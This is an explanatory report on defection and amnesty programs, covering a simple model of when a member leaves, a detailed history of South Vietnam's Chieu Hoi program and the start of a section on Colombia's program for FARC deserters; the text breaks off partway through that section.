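# Defection and Amnesty Programs for Insurgents and Criminal Insiders

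## What is a defection program, and when does leaving pay?

A defection program is a standing government offer of safety and benefits to members of a hostile group who leave it. Governments fighting insurgents use these offers to reduce the enemy's numbers without killing or capturing every fighter. Prosecutors make a similar offer to mafia members, who can trade evidence for a shorter sentence and, if their lives are in danger, a new identity and relocation. Well-known cases include Chieu Hoi, which South Vietnam ran during the Vietnam War, Colombia's programs for guerrillas and paramilitaries, and the deals that prosecutors in the United States and Italy have made with mafiosi. Somalia has had a program since 2012 for people who leave al-Shabaab, the Islamist insurgency there. Global Voices' *Coming home from Al-Shabaab* (2026) gives an estimate of 3,000 participants, roughly 600 of them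 women, and adds that many more people try to go home without government help.

### One member who wants out

A guerrilla who wants to go home has broken the law, if only by joining his group, so the state may imprison him. His old comrades know his name and his village, and they may track him down. Taylor, Semmelrock and McDermott (2019), in *The Cost of Defection*, interviewed 32 people who had left al-Shabaab and found that their main worry was personal security, because the group hunts down and kills people who leave. This threat discourages others from leaving.

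A defector who survives may have no trade or savings, and his neighbors may not want him back. Global Voices reports that in Somalia, what happens to people who leave often depends less on official policy than on whether their communities accept them.

A potential defector may also doubt that the state will keep its promises. He has to give himself up first, and the state delivers its side of the bargain afterwards, when he no longer has a gun or a unit to go back to. In *On "Other War"* (2006), a review of five decades of counterinsurgency research by RAND, an American research organization, Austin Long argued that insurgents need a credible assurance that nobody will mistreat them if they surrender. In Iraq, he wrote, the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison and reports of torture by the interior ministry had done much to ruin that assurance.

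### Three designs

Governments make three kinds of offer to people in this man's position. The offers differ mainly in who makes the decision to leave and what the state wants in return.

A defection program is an offer that individual members of an armed group can accept at any time while the war continues. A fighter who accepts it goes through individual demobilization, which *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues, 2015) defines as leaving an armed group and the war with a promise of government benefits, typically in exchange for information. He differs from a deserter, who slips away without entering any program, and from a side-switcher, who keeps fighting for another group.

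**Collective demobilization** is the negotiated disbanding of a whole group. The leaders sign an agreement and bring their people in with them, and ordinary fighters may have no say. Oppenheim and colleagues note that in Colombia, paramilitary commanders decided whether and when to hand over both weapons and men.

The official vocabulary comes from peace agreements. *The UN Approach to DDR* (disarmament, demobilization and reintegration) defines demobilization as the formal and controlled discharge of active combatants from an armed force or group. Reinsertion is the short-term help with food, shelter, clothes or training that follows for up to a year. Reintegration is the longer process of becoming a civilian with a lasting job and income, and it has no fixed end date. The UN also lists four things a full program needs before it can work: a signed ceasefire or peace agreement, trust in the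 peace process, willingness among the warring parties, and a minimum of security. These conditions are hard to meet in the middle of a war, but a standing offer to individuals can do without the first three. The UN now says that people who leave armed groups should get help with reintegration even while the fighting continues.

In a **cooperation deal**, an offender gives evidence against others in exchange for a reduced charge or sentence. Under the UN convention against organized crime, every member state should consider milder punishment for an accused person who provides "substantial cooperation". *Mitigating punishment*, a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), explains why these deals differ between countries. In common-law systems, prosecutors can often choose not to charge a cooperating offender at all. Some civil-law countries oblige them to prosecute, so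 the reward has to come from the judge at sentencing.

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)9* (2022) calls such a person a collaborator of justice. The term covers someone who faces criminal charges or has been convicted of taking part in a criminal organization, and who agrees to cooperate, particularly by testifying. The state therefore often has leverage over him before bargaining starts. He usually can't cooperate in secret, because the Council of Europe treats anonymous testimony as exceptional and holds that no conviction should rest solely or decisively on it. Defendants normally learn who testified against them, so cooperation deals often come with witness protection, which means relocation, a new identity and support, in some cases for life.

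### What an amnesty promises

A standing offer or a peace agreement may include an amnesty, a legal promise not to prosecute, or not to punish, a class of past offenses. *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2009), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), explains that an amnesty covers only conduct that came before it, since a promise about future crimes would invite people to commit them. The guide distinguishes an amnesty from a pardon, which spares a convicted person some or all of the sentence but leaves the conviction standing. In counterinsurgency, the promise is normally conditional. David Galula, a French officer who fought in Algeria and later wrote for RAND, wanted leniency to depend on a full confession and on cooperation from then on.

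States face limits on the amnesty they can promise. The UN will not endorse a peace agreement that grants amnesty for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity or gross violations of human rights. OHCHR argues that such amnesties have often failed to achieve even their own goals, and cites the amnesty in Sierra Leone's 1999 peace agreement, which neither ended the war nor deterred further atrocities. Mediators tend to be less absolute. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Amnesty A Blessing in Disguise* (2020) accepts that an amnesty can entrench impunity and promote violence, but considers it constructive when it helps advance a peace accord or encourages fighters to give up the armed struggle.

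The dispute may not matter much for the guerrilla in the example if rebellion is the worst thing he has done, but it matters a great deal for a commander responsible for massacres, who may be the person the government most wants to leave. An amnesty also may not last. Argentina passed amnesty laws in the 1980s, but its Congress annulled them retroactively in 2003, and the Supreme Court upheld the annulment in 2005. OHCHR presents this as a success for justice, and it may well be one. A fighter considering an amnesty elsewhere could also reasonably conclude that a later parliament can revoke it.

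### What the state gets

According to Oppenheim and colleagues, governments pay for defections from insurgent groups because each one removes a fighter, embarrasses the group by showing that it can't keep its people, and brings in information about how the group works. Governments can collect a lot of information this way. *Why They Join, Why They Fight, and Why They Leave* (Rosenau, Espach and colleagues, 2014) describes a Colombian government database of more than 15,000 interview transcripts from people who had left the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla army, and other violent groups.

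The state mainly wants convictions from a cooperation deal. Insiders can testify to who gave an order, and the Council of Europe notes that their evidence is often crucial in serious cases, where investigators may struggle to get the same facts any other way. A negotiated disbanding brings out the most fighters at once, but it may produce less information because the leaders write the terms and have their own secrets to protect.

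A less obvious gain is distrust inside the group, and the British campaign against communist insurgents in Malaya shows how a government can create it. According to the RAND review, an ordinary insurgent who surrendered could collect $875 (about $6,500 in 2005 dollars), a platoon leader $2,300 and a province secretary $16,000. Anyone whose information led to the capture or killing of an insurgent got roughly 75 percent of what that insurgent could have collected by surrendering. These rewards were cumulative, so information on a whole platoon could earn a large sum. Every man in the platoon therefore knew how much the others could make by informing on him. The drawback is that people will also denounce neighbors they dislike. Long's remedy was to require several sources before an arrest and to check the information before paying.

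### The leaving condition

When does it make sense for the member to go? A rough answer needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that the state keeps its promise and protects him. L is the value to him of the life he gets if it does, D is the harm he suffers if it doesn't, and S is the value of staying where he is. He leaves when

p·L − (1 − p)·D > S

The left side is what he can expect from leaving: the good outcome weighted by its chance, minus the bad outcome weighted by its own. Solving for p gives the form that is easier to use:

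p > (S + D) / (L + D)

If L = 10, D = 40 and S = 2, the new life is five times as good as the present one, and a broken promise, which ends in prison or death, is four times as bad as a kept promise is good. For leaving to be the better choice, p must exceed 42/50, or 0.84. A member who puts the chance that the state will protect him at 0.8 therefore stays, even though he would much prefer the new life.

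The government can try to bring that threshold down in several ways. The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Case | L | D | S | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Harm of a failed promise halved | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Value of life afterwards doubled | 20 | 40 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Staying made worse | 10 | 40 | −5 | 0.70 |

Moving his parents and children out of the group's reach would lower D, because a failure would then harm only him. Job training, a stipend or a community willing to take him back would raise L. Military or police pressure lowers S, which becomes negative when staying is worse than nothing because he is hungry, hunted and sleeping in a different place every night. All three changes together lower the threshold to 15/40, or 0.375, so he would leave even if he thought the state more likely to betray him than not.

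The numbers are illustrative, and the sizes of the three changes are not comparable. In this example, lowering S by one point reduces the threshold to 0.82, and raising L by one point reduces it nearly as much, but lowering D by one point barely changes it. The formula does not account for what a one-point change in each would cost the government.

The government can also try to raise p directly. Suppose the member puts it at 0.6. Leaving is then worth 6 − 16 = −10 to him. If the government doubles the reward, leaving is still worth only −4, which is less than the 2 he gets by staying. If it instead keeps the original reward and persuades him that p is 0.9, leaving is worth 9 − 4 = 5, so he goes. Robert Komer, who ran the nonmilitary side of the American effort in Vietnam, came to much the same view from the Malayan record. In a study that RAND quotes, he wrote that above a certain sum, the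 money often mattered less than the informer's estimate of which side could better protect or hide him, and that the program made no progress until the government could offer protection.

The member's decision depends on his own estimate of p, and he may not trust what the government tells him. Some Viet Cong who defected under Chieu Hoi had first asked relatives to check that the offer was genuine. Oppenheim and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that demobilizations in Colombia rose as former fighters told their old comrades they were safe.

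The table may overstate the effect of pressure. If there is no way out, men under harder pressure may just fight on because they see no alternative, which the RAND review calls the "cornered rat" problem. That is a reason to make the offer alongside the offensive. But even in Colombia, where an offer was open, Oppenheim and colleagues' survey found no sign that guerrillas who felt more besieged by the army were more likely to demobilize. The case for pressure looks simpler with an arrested mafioso, because S already includes the sentence he will serve if he keeps quiet. A long enough sentence can make S very negative before anyone offers him anything.

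### What the condition leaves out

Loyalty is the largest omission. It doesn't behave like a wage, so adding it to S as a bonus for staying would describe it poorly. *Why Rebels Stop Fighting* starts from the observation that armed groups typically fight for things like independence or justice, which everyone will enjoy if the group wins, including those who went home early. The hope of victory therefore gives a purely selfish fighter little reason to stay, yet people do stay. Nussio and Oppenheim argue that mafias, gangs and insurgencies bind members closely to one another and limit their ties to outsiders, and that the effects last for years after a member has left. Conviction can also lead people to leave. Some of the al-Shabaab members whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed had joined out of religious zeal, and the same zeal led them to leave once they concluded that the group was not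 obeying the faith.

Family also fits the formula badly. The formula has one person weighing his own prospects, but a real member may have a brother in the same unit whom the commander will question first, or a mother who has been begging him to come home. The formula also leaves out the group's response. A commander or boss who knows about the offer will guard his people more closely or pay them better, and economists who model leniency for accomplices include that response in their models.

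The condition also assumes that the member knows about the offer. Many don't, or have heard only their commander's version. Somalia's national program takes in al-Shabaab members whom the authorities class as low risk. According to *Voices of Al-Shabaab*, from the UN mission in Somalia (UNSOM), one of the program's core objectives is a publicity campaign to explain how to leave and what defectors will receive.

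## How did Chieu Hoi work in Vietnam, and did it weaken the insurgency?

South Vietnam launched Chieu Hoi in April 1963. The name combines the Vietnamese words for "appeal" and "return", but Americans usually called the program Open Arms. By the end of 1971, officials had counted 193,324 people who defected to the government under the program. *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (Koch, 1973), a RAND report, is the most detailed account. Koch had helped develop the program in the field, relied mostly on the people who ran it for information, and left a critical assessment to others. Her figures are therefore more useful than her judgments, though they also need to be treated with some care.

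### The Malayan model

Two groups of advisers persuaded President Ngo Dinh Diem's government to adopt the idea at about the same time. Sir Robert Thompson, head of the British Advisory Mission in Saigon, proposed it directly to Diem, based on the surrender policy Britain had used against communist guerrillas in Malaya. Two Americans, Rufus Phillips and Charles Bohannan, went with a Vietnamese colonel to Diem's brother Nhu. They based their proposal on the Philippines, where President Magsaysay had offered amnesty and land to the Huk rebels.

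In Malaya, the British had imprisoned and tried captured guerrillas but helped those who surrendered return to private life. A surrendered guerrilla got this help only after he had carried out a specific task against his old comrades, one damaging enough that they would not take him back. This gave the British some proof that he meant it and made it hard for him to change his mind. The British defined surrender fairly broadly. They included even a man who put up his hands after running out of ammunition, because he had chosen not to fight to the death and they thought he might be open to persuasion.

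South Vietnam modeled its offer on Malaya's but dropped the compulsory task. It accepted nearly anyone who surrendered voluntarily, and it asked for volunteers to work against the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. Diem and Nhu didn't want an amnesty. Diem's proclamation of April 17, 1963 let fighters rejoin their families and promised state help to those with no means of support, but people in trouble with the courts had to earn clemency through "meritorious patriotic acts". The government later offered an explicit amnesty, though the 1967 version excluded major crimes committed before a person joined the Viet Cong.

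In the first three months, 4,656 people came in. Koch thinks many of them had been ready to leave and were waiting for some assurance of decent treatment. Diem's government then entered a crisis with the country's Buddhists, and the army overthrew him in November. Monthly arrivals fell from 1,700 in May to under 100 by the coup. Life in the jungle had not become easier over those six months, but the Saigon government's promises had become much less credible.

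The government also broke promises because it was disorganized. In the last week of November 1964, about 4,000 Viet Cong surrendered in one province of the Mekong Delta after a propaganda campaign that the Ministry of Information had run without telling provincial officials. Nobody had arranged food, beds or medical care, and most of them left within a week. The official total for 1964 is only 5,417, so either this one episode makes up most of it or the count left many of these people out.

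### From the leaflet to release

A village guerrilla in the late 1960s probably first learned of Chieu Hoi from a leaflet. Aircraft dropped 713 million leaflets in March 1969 alone. The best known was a safe-conduct pass, printed in several languages, which the holder could show to any allied soldier. The pass was optional, since the rules gave rallier status to anyone who turned himself in voluntarily. The program also broadcast appeals by radio and from loudspeakers on aircraft.

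The early material was often clumsy. *The Chieu Hoi Program and Perceptions of Reality* (Chaput 2000), a US Naval Academy thesis, traces much of it to themes the American military had used in Korea, such as ancestor worship and sex appeal. Koch mentions leaflets that showed a Vietnamese peasant sitting where a real one would have squatted. Former Viet Cong turned out to be the better writers.

Leaflets alone rarely persuaded fighters to defect. Douglas Pike, an American specialist on the Viet Cong, believed that half of all defections were negotiated through relatives, friends or officials, while other fighters walked out of the jungle with a pass. Defections rose to two to three times the usual number in the weeks around Tet, the lunar new year, because fighters went home to their families then and the government aimed its largest campaign at those families.

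After giving himself up, the rallier went to a reception center, usually in his own province. Police and military intelligence officers interviewed him there to learn where his unit was, where it hid its weapons, and whether he was a genuine defector or an infiltrator. The staff took his fingerprints. Ordinary guerrillas stayed at the provincial center, while political officers and all North Vietnamese soldiers went on to a national center in Saigon. His wife and children could live with him at the center, and he received small allowances for food, clothes and spending money.

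The rallier was then supposed to take a 72-hour political course. The course was weak for years. Instructors often read aloud from a prepared text to a mixed audience, some of whom had barely been to school. Former Viet Cong organizers, who knew how to run political training, found it dismal. Even in 1969, only about 60 percent of ralliers got any political instruction. The government improved the course mainly by hiring ralliers to teach it.

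Vocational training was voluntary, and most ralliers preferred to rest. The provincial centers taught simple trades such as sewing, barbering, carpentry and basic mechanics. About 12,000 ralliers completed some training between 1964 and 1969, fewer than one in ten of those who defected in those years.

The government released defectors after 45 to 60 days with a six-month draft deferment. They still needed identity cards, and the police checks could take six to eight months until officials shortened the procedure. Employers were wary of them. A 1966 survey by the American information office in Saigon found that 63 percent of respondents had farmed before they joined the Viet Cong, but only 11 percent farmed after leaving the program. Unemployment among them rose from 2 to 14 percent. The sample leaned toward provinces with good records, so defectors elsewhere may have done worse. Those whose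 home villages were in Viet Cong hands could move to one of about 38 special hamlets, where the government gave each family a garden plot and building materials. Living there cut them off from their neighbors and made them easy for Viet Cong reprisal squads to find.

### Ralliers who went back to war

About a fifth of ralliers volunteered for military or paramilitary service. Some wanted the protection of an armed group, while others wanted a wage or a chance to choose their unit before they were drafted.

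The armed propaganda teams, which the government began forming in 1964, sent ralliers back into contested villages to talk about the program. They persuaded people mainly by showing that ralliers were alive. Viet Cong organizers told their men that the government killed or tortured anyone who surrendered, and a rallier whom the villagers knew could disprove this by appearing in person. An American adviser in 1970 called the teams the program's most effective single means of persuasion. Arming them took years because South Vietnamese officials feared giving guns to former enemies. In October 1967 only 839 of 2,169 team members had a weapon, and most of the rest were armed only after Robert Komer angrily intervened. Province chiefs also liked to use the teams to guard their own headquarters.

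The Kit Carson Scouts were defectors who served with American combat units. The program grew out of a rumor in the spring of 1966, when the Viet Cong told villagers near Danang that US Marines had tortured and killed Ngo Van Bay, a guerrilla who had defected. An American adviser arranged for Bay and two others to go back and show themselves. The Marines then took on six defectors as scouts, who knew the area and could recognize their former associates. Five of the six later died in action. The force grew to 1,517 by the end of 1968 and to more than 2,500 in June 1969, then shrank to about 400 by the end of 1971 as American units went home. Scouts located mines and weapons caches, helped with interrogations and taught American soldiers how Viet Cong sappers worked.

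An average scout earned about 9,000 piastres a month, compared with 3,450 for an ordinary member of a propaganda team. Koch calls the scouts one of the most useful small American initiatives of the war. She notes that scouts tended to be loyal to their American units, and that South Vietnamese soldiers resented their uniforms and privileges. This left the scouts vulnerable once the Americans withdrew. They could in theory enlist in the South Vietnamese forces, but Koch doubted that those forces would ever fully accept them.

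### How many came in, and at what cost

Koch gives the following counts. "Fighters" covers guerrillas and regular soldiers, "political" covers civilian members of the movement, and "other" covers porters, draft dodgers and followers who had actively helped it. The last column shows how many of the fighters belonged to North Vietnam's regular army.

| Year | All ralliers | Fighters | Political | Other | North Vietnamese regulars |
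|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 11,248 | – | – | – | – |
| 1964 | 5,417 | – | – | – | – |
| 1965 | 11,123 | 7,898 | 3,225 | – | – |
| 1966 | 20,242 | 12,897 | 6,303 | 1,042 | – |
| 1967 | 27,178 | 17,672 | 7,877 | 1,629 | 146 |
| 1968 | 18,171 | 12,569 | 3,825 | 1,777 | 284 |
| 1969 | 47,023 | 28,405 | 12,648 | 5,970 | 368 |
| 1970 | 32,565 | 17,092 | 11,361 | 4,112 | 245 |
| 1971 | 20,357 | 10,914 | 6,645 | 2,798 | 65 |

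These add up to 193,324, but many accounts give a total of about 160,000. *Chieu Hoi Program* (2012), for example, reports almost 160,000 deserters and 11,200 weapons, and calls the results meager. The smaller total is probably a running count from the summer of 1970 that later writers took for the final one. Koch's monthly counts, added to the totals for earlier years, give 159,661 at the end of July 1970 and 162,991 at the end of August. The weapons figure is harder to explain, because Koch counts 25,129 weapons turned in between 1967 and 1970 alone.

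The cost figures are less tidy. Officials put the cost per rallier at $14 in the early years and $350 in 1969. For 1967, Koch gives $250 in one place and more than $350 in another. The planners had budgeted that year for 45,000 ralliers and got 27,178, so the lower figure may rest on the number they expected. Dividing her figures for the whole program by the number of people who came in gives a rougher but more consistent series:

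| Year | Program cost or budget | Ralliers | Cost per rallier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | $9.9 million | 27,178 | $364 |
| 1968 | $22.9 million | 18,171 | $1,260 |
| 1969 | $28.5 million | 47,023 | $606 |
| 1970 | $12.9 million | 32,565 | $396 |

Even the 1968 figure is tiny next to the cost of finding and killing a guerrilla. This is the main reason American officials thought Chieu Hoi had the best benefit-to-cost ratio of anything they were doing in Vietnam. The comparison is fair only if the rallier would otherwise have kept fighting.

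### Who rallied, and why

From 1967 to 1971, 60 percent of ralliers were fighters, 29 percent were political members and 11 percent were "other". Fewer than one in a hundred were North Vietnamese regulars. Everyone who studied the program agreed that nearly all ralliers were junior, though it left no full count by rank. According to surveys from the mid-1960s, the typical rallier was between 15 and 25, had at most two years of schooling, had worked on a farm, and had spent less than a year with the Viet Cong as a village guerrilla or minor civilian official. Exceptions included Le Xuan Chuyen, a lieutenant colonel who had been deputy chief of a Viet Cong division and went on to direct the national center in Saigon. In 1970, officials in the Mekong Delta counted 640 "ranking" Viet Cong among their 19,587 ralliers.

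The RAND study *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966) examined why people defected, using interviews with former Viet Cong and the personnel cards of more than a thousand who had defected in 1965 and 1966. According to Koch's summary, most had several reasons, and ideology was seldom one of them. Defectors were hungry or ill, afraid of dying without a proper burial, tired of supervision, or worried about their families. Few mentioned Viet Cong defeats. Many still approved of some of the movement's aims and expected it to win the war.

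That last finding casts doubt on the idea that defections measured political support for the government. Defectors who expected the government to lose had usually left because they couldn't stand another rainy season in the jungle. Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, concluded that defectors had physically left the Viet Cong but remained with it in spirit.

Recruitment also affected defection. Paul Berman, who also studied the Viet Cong's army, found that the 39 defectors who had been forced to join had served a median of 7.5 months before leaving, compared with 36 months for the 85 volunteers. These groups are small and include only people who left, but they suggest that the harsher conscription the Viet Cong adopted in the 1960s brought in many of the people whom the program could most easily persuade to defect.

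Senior men had more to lose by defecting, because a peasant's son could rise in the Viet Cong to a position that South Vietnamese society would never have given him. American advisers understood this and pressed for a policy of national reconciliation, which promised ralliers careers that matched their experience and ability. Prime Minister Nguyen Cao Ky proclaimed it in April 1967. The South Vietnamese cabinet disliked the policy, partly because many officials had lost relatives to the people they would now have to promote, and partly because they feared it would lead to a coalition government. Komer later said the results were "almost nil". Former Viet Cong officers could take an examination to enter the South Vietnamese army at a suitable rank, but none had volunteered to take it by the end of 1971.

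Lucian Pye, who studied the program for RAND in its early years, argued that Saigon was using Chieu Hoi to drain manpower from the Viet Cong when it needed a political plan for living with its former enemies after the war. Since the government would not share power or status, it had little to offer the people whose defection would have hurt the Viet Cong most.

### Leaflets, pressure and territory

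American propaganda officers believed that their campaigns persuaded people to defect. Official claims reproduced in *The Nguyen Trai PSYOP Campaign* credit one campaign with the dramatic rise in ralliers in 1969. Many ralliers said that the safe-conduct pass had encouraged them. After one battle, 90 percent of the Viet Cong whom allied troops could search, whether dead, wounded or captured, were carrying leaflets. These men had not surrendered voluntarily, which suggests that leaflets reached many people without persuading them to defect.

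Nobody measured the effect properly at the time. When Barry Zorthian, who directed American psychological operations, asked his field staff in 1967 how many leaflets and loudspeaker flights each province had received, he found that such records hardly existed. Comparing the dates of leaflet drops and defections gives a cruder measure. Just before Tet in 1966, aircraft dropped 132 million leaflets in two days, and 2,336 people rallied in the next three weeks, about twice the average pace for that year. But defections rose every Tet, so the leaflets' effect is hard to separate from the holiday's. Leaflets couldn't prevent a sharp fall in defections during the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese Tet offensive of 1968, when only 2,541 people rallied in the first quarter, against 10,603 a year earlier.

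A change in what the leaflets offered doesn't explain the number of ralliers any better. Chaput dates a shift from family themes to money and other tangible rewards to around 1967 or 1968, but the number of ralliers fell by a third in 1968, then more than doubled in 1969.

Control of territory fits the record more closely. By 1967 American planners had noticed that large numbers of Viet Cong defected only when an area passed suddenly to the government, and that the rate declined as the area settled down. Central provinces such as Binh Dinh, where allied troops cleared and held ground, helped their region supply more than 30 percent of all ralliers in every quarter from late 1965 to mid-1967. In 1969 the government expanded in the Mekong Delta, which produced 70 percent of that year's ralliers. By 1971 the government had absorbed the areas where Viet Cong support was weak, and the number of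 ralliers fell.

When government troops moved into a district for good, a local guerrilla had several reasons to rally. He could reach them without a long and dangerous walk, and the Viet Cong could no longer hold his family hostage or take its land. In terms of the leaving condition, a failed promise would do less harm, and the promise became easier to believe.

Military pressure alone had a more mixed effect. Air attacks and constant movement wore men down, and the confusion of battle gave some of them their only chance to slip away. But Koch lists search-and-destroy operations, in which troops swept through an area and then left, among the things that deterred people from rallying. Soldiers in heavy fighting were often reluctant to accept prisoners, let alone defectors, which could make surrender too dangerous to try.

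This pattern makes it hard to credit Chieu Hoi with weakening the insurgency. If taking territory produced ralliers, then many of the 47,023 people who came in during 1969 were a result of the government's gains, not a cause of them. When the government took over a village, a young man there had to find some way to live under it. He could rally, get an identity card and join the local militia. For him, rallying may have been more a way to get legal papers than a decision to abandon a war he would otherwise have kept fighting. Nobody knows how many ralliers were like him, and Koch's breakdown can't be used to separate them from men who left an active unit.

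### False, repeated and paid-for ralliers

Some ralliers had never been insurgents. American advisers judged that only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 ralliers were genuine. Others rallied twice. A man could go home after his two months at the center, be conscripted by the Viet Cong again, and rally again. For most of the program's life, officials had no reliable way to identify repeat ralliers.

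Pressure to meet targets made the counts less reliable. The government set national targets, such as 5,000 ralliers in the three months from November 1968, and some reached the provinces as quotas. In March 1969, Raymond Jones, who headed the American side of the program, ordered an end to quotas imposed from above because they had proved counterproductive.

The worst inflation came from a scheme to pay third parties, which began in two Delta provinces in the summer of 1967 and went nationwide in November 1968. Anyone who persuaded a Viet Cong member to rally could claim a reward of 3,000 piastres (about $25) for an ordinary guerrilla, rising to 250,000 (about $2,100) for the commander of a military region. This was sensible in principle, since relatives and friends were already doing much of the persuading. The rallier had to confirm who had persuaded him, and a provincial committee then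 decided whether to pay.

Neither check worked, because the rallier and his supposed sponsor could both gain from a lie. Staff at the centers approached new arrivals who had come in on their own and offered to split the reward if they named a sponsor. Some of the sponsors were government officials. Local staff had earned 1,000 piastres a month in 1965, and even the lowest reward was three times that. People with honest claims waited a long time for their money or never got it. Officials attributed three-quarters of the ralliers in the first half of 1969 to the reward scheme, and later reclassified some of the year's ralliers as refugees or forced laborers. They shut the scheme down that summer.

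The rewards probably don't fully explain the 1969 peak, because at least half of that year's ralliers arrived after July, when the scheme had ended or was about to. The advisers generally agreed that the government had spent a lot of money without gaining many defections that would not have happened anyway.

Reclassified prisoners raised the 1971 count of ralliers. The government could convert a captured Viet Cong fighter to rallier status if he met certain conditions. It converted 2,297 prisoners in November, which raised that month's official figure from 793 to 3,090, the highest of the year.

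Infiltrators posing as ralliers were another danger. Evidence of them first appeared in 1967, but an investigation in 1968 and 1969 found few. In the spring of 1971, the Viet Cong overran 31 militia outposts, up from nine in the same period of 1970, and there were signs that false ralliers had joined some of the garrisons and helped the attackers. Koch found no cumulative figure for infiltration. Genuine ralliers at the centers were among the best people at spotting infiltrators, since they would also suffer if an infiltrator succeeded.

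Most ralliers seem to have stayed away from the Viet Cong. Spot checks suggested that less than 2 percent went back, but with so little tracking, that figure is weak evidence. During the Tet Offensive, a harder test of their loyalty, no rallier on record changed sides, according to Koch, and many fought to defend the centers where they were staying. Some officials had expected them to rise up as a fifth column. But the ralliers had good reason to defend the centers, because the Viet Cong had made them a target and treated defection as a crime punishable by death.

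### Intelligence

Until 1967, the government got little information from its ralliers. The American command then sent a military intelligence officer to each region to make sure the right people questioned them. By that autumn, the command's intelligence staff said most of its valuable information came from ralliers.

In April 1968 a rallier named Tran Van Dac revealed plans for a second wave of attacks in May. Ogden Williams, who then ran the American side of the program, credited Dac with the failure of those attacks and argued that this alone justified Chieu Hoi's entire cost for the year. Williams was not a neutral judge, and his claim is hard to check because nobody can say what the attacks would have achieved without the warning. He also credited ralliers with the discovery of most of the weapons caches found around Saigon, including long-range rockets.

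The one larger-scale figure is from 1970, when ralliers supplied the information behind 21.2 percent of the cases in which the government killed, captured or won over a member of the Viet Cong's political organization. These operations were part of the program Americans called Phoenix. The percentage shows where the tips came from, but not whether they were accurate or whether every target was what the informant said he was.

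Weapons were easier to verify. The government paid ralliers for them, from about 1,200 piastres for a pistol up to a million for leading troops to a large cache. Some allied soldiers kept the guns as trophies and refused to give ralliers the receipts they needed to collect payment, which damaged the program's credibility.

### Effect on the insurgency

In 1967, the number of fighters who rallied was about a fifth of the number allied forces killed or captured. According to one official calculation, more than 3,000 allied troops would have died removing them in battle. That figure assumes that each would have fought as hard as the average enemy soldier until killed or captured. Many were part-time guerrillas about to quit, so the program probably saved considerably fewer lives. Koch concedes that such calculations rest on unexamined assumptions.

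The Viet Cong fighters who defected in 1969 equaled 20 percent of the Viet Cong's estimated military strength, compared with 7 to 12 percent in the other years from 1967 to 1971. The Viet Cong recruited an estimated 57,000 people in 1969, so the defection of about 28,000 fighters would have offset about half of its recruitment that year. These ratios are rough because the official estimates of strength, recruitment and losses came from separate sources and don't reconcile well.

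Viet Cong records support the view that defections hurt the insurgency. In a captured assessment from April 1971, a regional headquarters reported that half of the local guerrillas in some districts had gone over to the government and that village cadres were abandoning their posts. The headquarters had no reason to flatter Saigon, but it may have exaggerated the problem to get help or excuse failure, and one region cannot represent the whole country. The assessment is still better evidence than anything the program's managers wrote about themselves.

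Chieu Hoi did most of its damage to the village guerrillas and very little to the North Vietnamese army, which took Saigon in 1975. Official estimates for 1969 imply that about 100,000 North Vietnamese soldiers were in the South, and 368 of them defected under the program that year, fewer than four in a thousand. They were far from home, so the program could not offer them a return to their families, and they had no relatives nearby to arrange a surrender. As the Viet Cong lost local men and found fewer recruits, the communist side came to depend more on these northerners.

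Later writers have drawn different lessons from the program. Tovy (2012), in *Learning from the Past for Present Counterinsurgency Conflicts*, presents the advantages the Americans gained from it as relevant to Afghanistan and Iraq. Chaput considers it almost impossible to judge whether the propaganda helped the American cause, and studies how officials came to believe that it did. He seems right about the propaganda, but the evidence indicates that the program as a whole removed tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters at little cost and produced useful intelligence, mostly where the government was already gaining ground.

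### After 1975

Koch's account covers events only to the end of 1971, and she still thought a ceasefire could turn Chieu Hoi into a channel for national reconciliation. The communists won the war in April 1975, and the government that had promised to protect the ralliers ceased to exist. The new authorities sent large numbers of people who had served the old government to re-education camps. It is unclear how many ralliers were among them, or how many ralliers the victors killed or left alone.

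Better record-keeping may have added to the danger. Officials had tried for years to track where ralliers went after leaving the centers. By 1971 they had set up an automated system under the national police, with fingerprints and a record of each move between provinces, and had scheduled a complete census of ralliers for 1972. These records would have helped the government protect people and catch infiltrators, but they would have been just as useful to an enemy who captured them. A rallier in 1969 had to consider both whether officials would keep their promises and whether the government, which fell six years later, would last long enough to do so.

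## Why did fighters desert the FARC one at a time?

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia, or FARC, grew out of earlier communist guerrilla groups and fought the Colombian state from at least 1964 until a peace accord in 2016. In 2002 it had about 21,000 armed guerrillas, along with many thousands of militia members who worked for it in the towns. It made much of its money from coca, the crop used to make cocaine, but paid its fighters no wages. Recruits got food, clothes and some protection, and their commanders expected them to stay for life. Peace talks collapsed early in 2002, and Álvaro Uribe won the presidency that year on a promise to take a hard line. With American military aid, his government pushed the FARC into more remote country. It also tried to persuade guerrillas to leave, and more than 19,000 FARC members did so over the next 15 years.

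### The program for deserters

Uribe's government created the Program for Humanitarian Attention to the Demobilized (PAHD, its Spanish acronym) in 2002, and the Ministry of Defense ran it. Rosenau and colleagues list three goals: to get members of illegal armed groups to surrender, to weaken and demoralize those groups, and to help those who left return to society.

A 1997 law already offered amnesty to rebels who gave up. According to Oppenheim and colleagues, it excluded crimes against humanity, which in Colombia included kidnapping, terrorism and homicide. A 2005 law covered people excluded from the amnesty and capped their sentences at five to eight years if they confessed everything. A guerrilla who had guarded hostages therefore had more to fear from the courts than one who had only carried a rifle.

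A guerrilla could surrender to any soldier, police officer or civilian official. Within hours, the army, marines or police gave him food, new clothes, a medical examination and protection, and interviewed him. He had to show that he had belonged to an armed group and was leaving voluntarily. A committee from several agencies met weekly to review the interviews and decide whom to accept. The ministry's records for August 2002 to August 2017 cover 33,592 people from all armed groups. The ministry refused to certify 3,816 of them. Some impostors probably still got through, since anyone from a FARC area might know enough to sound convincing. Chieu Hoi had no comparable screening for most of its existence.

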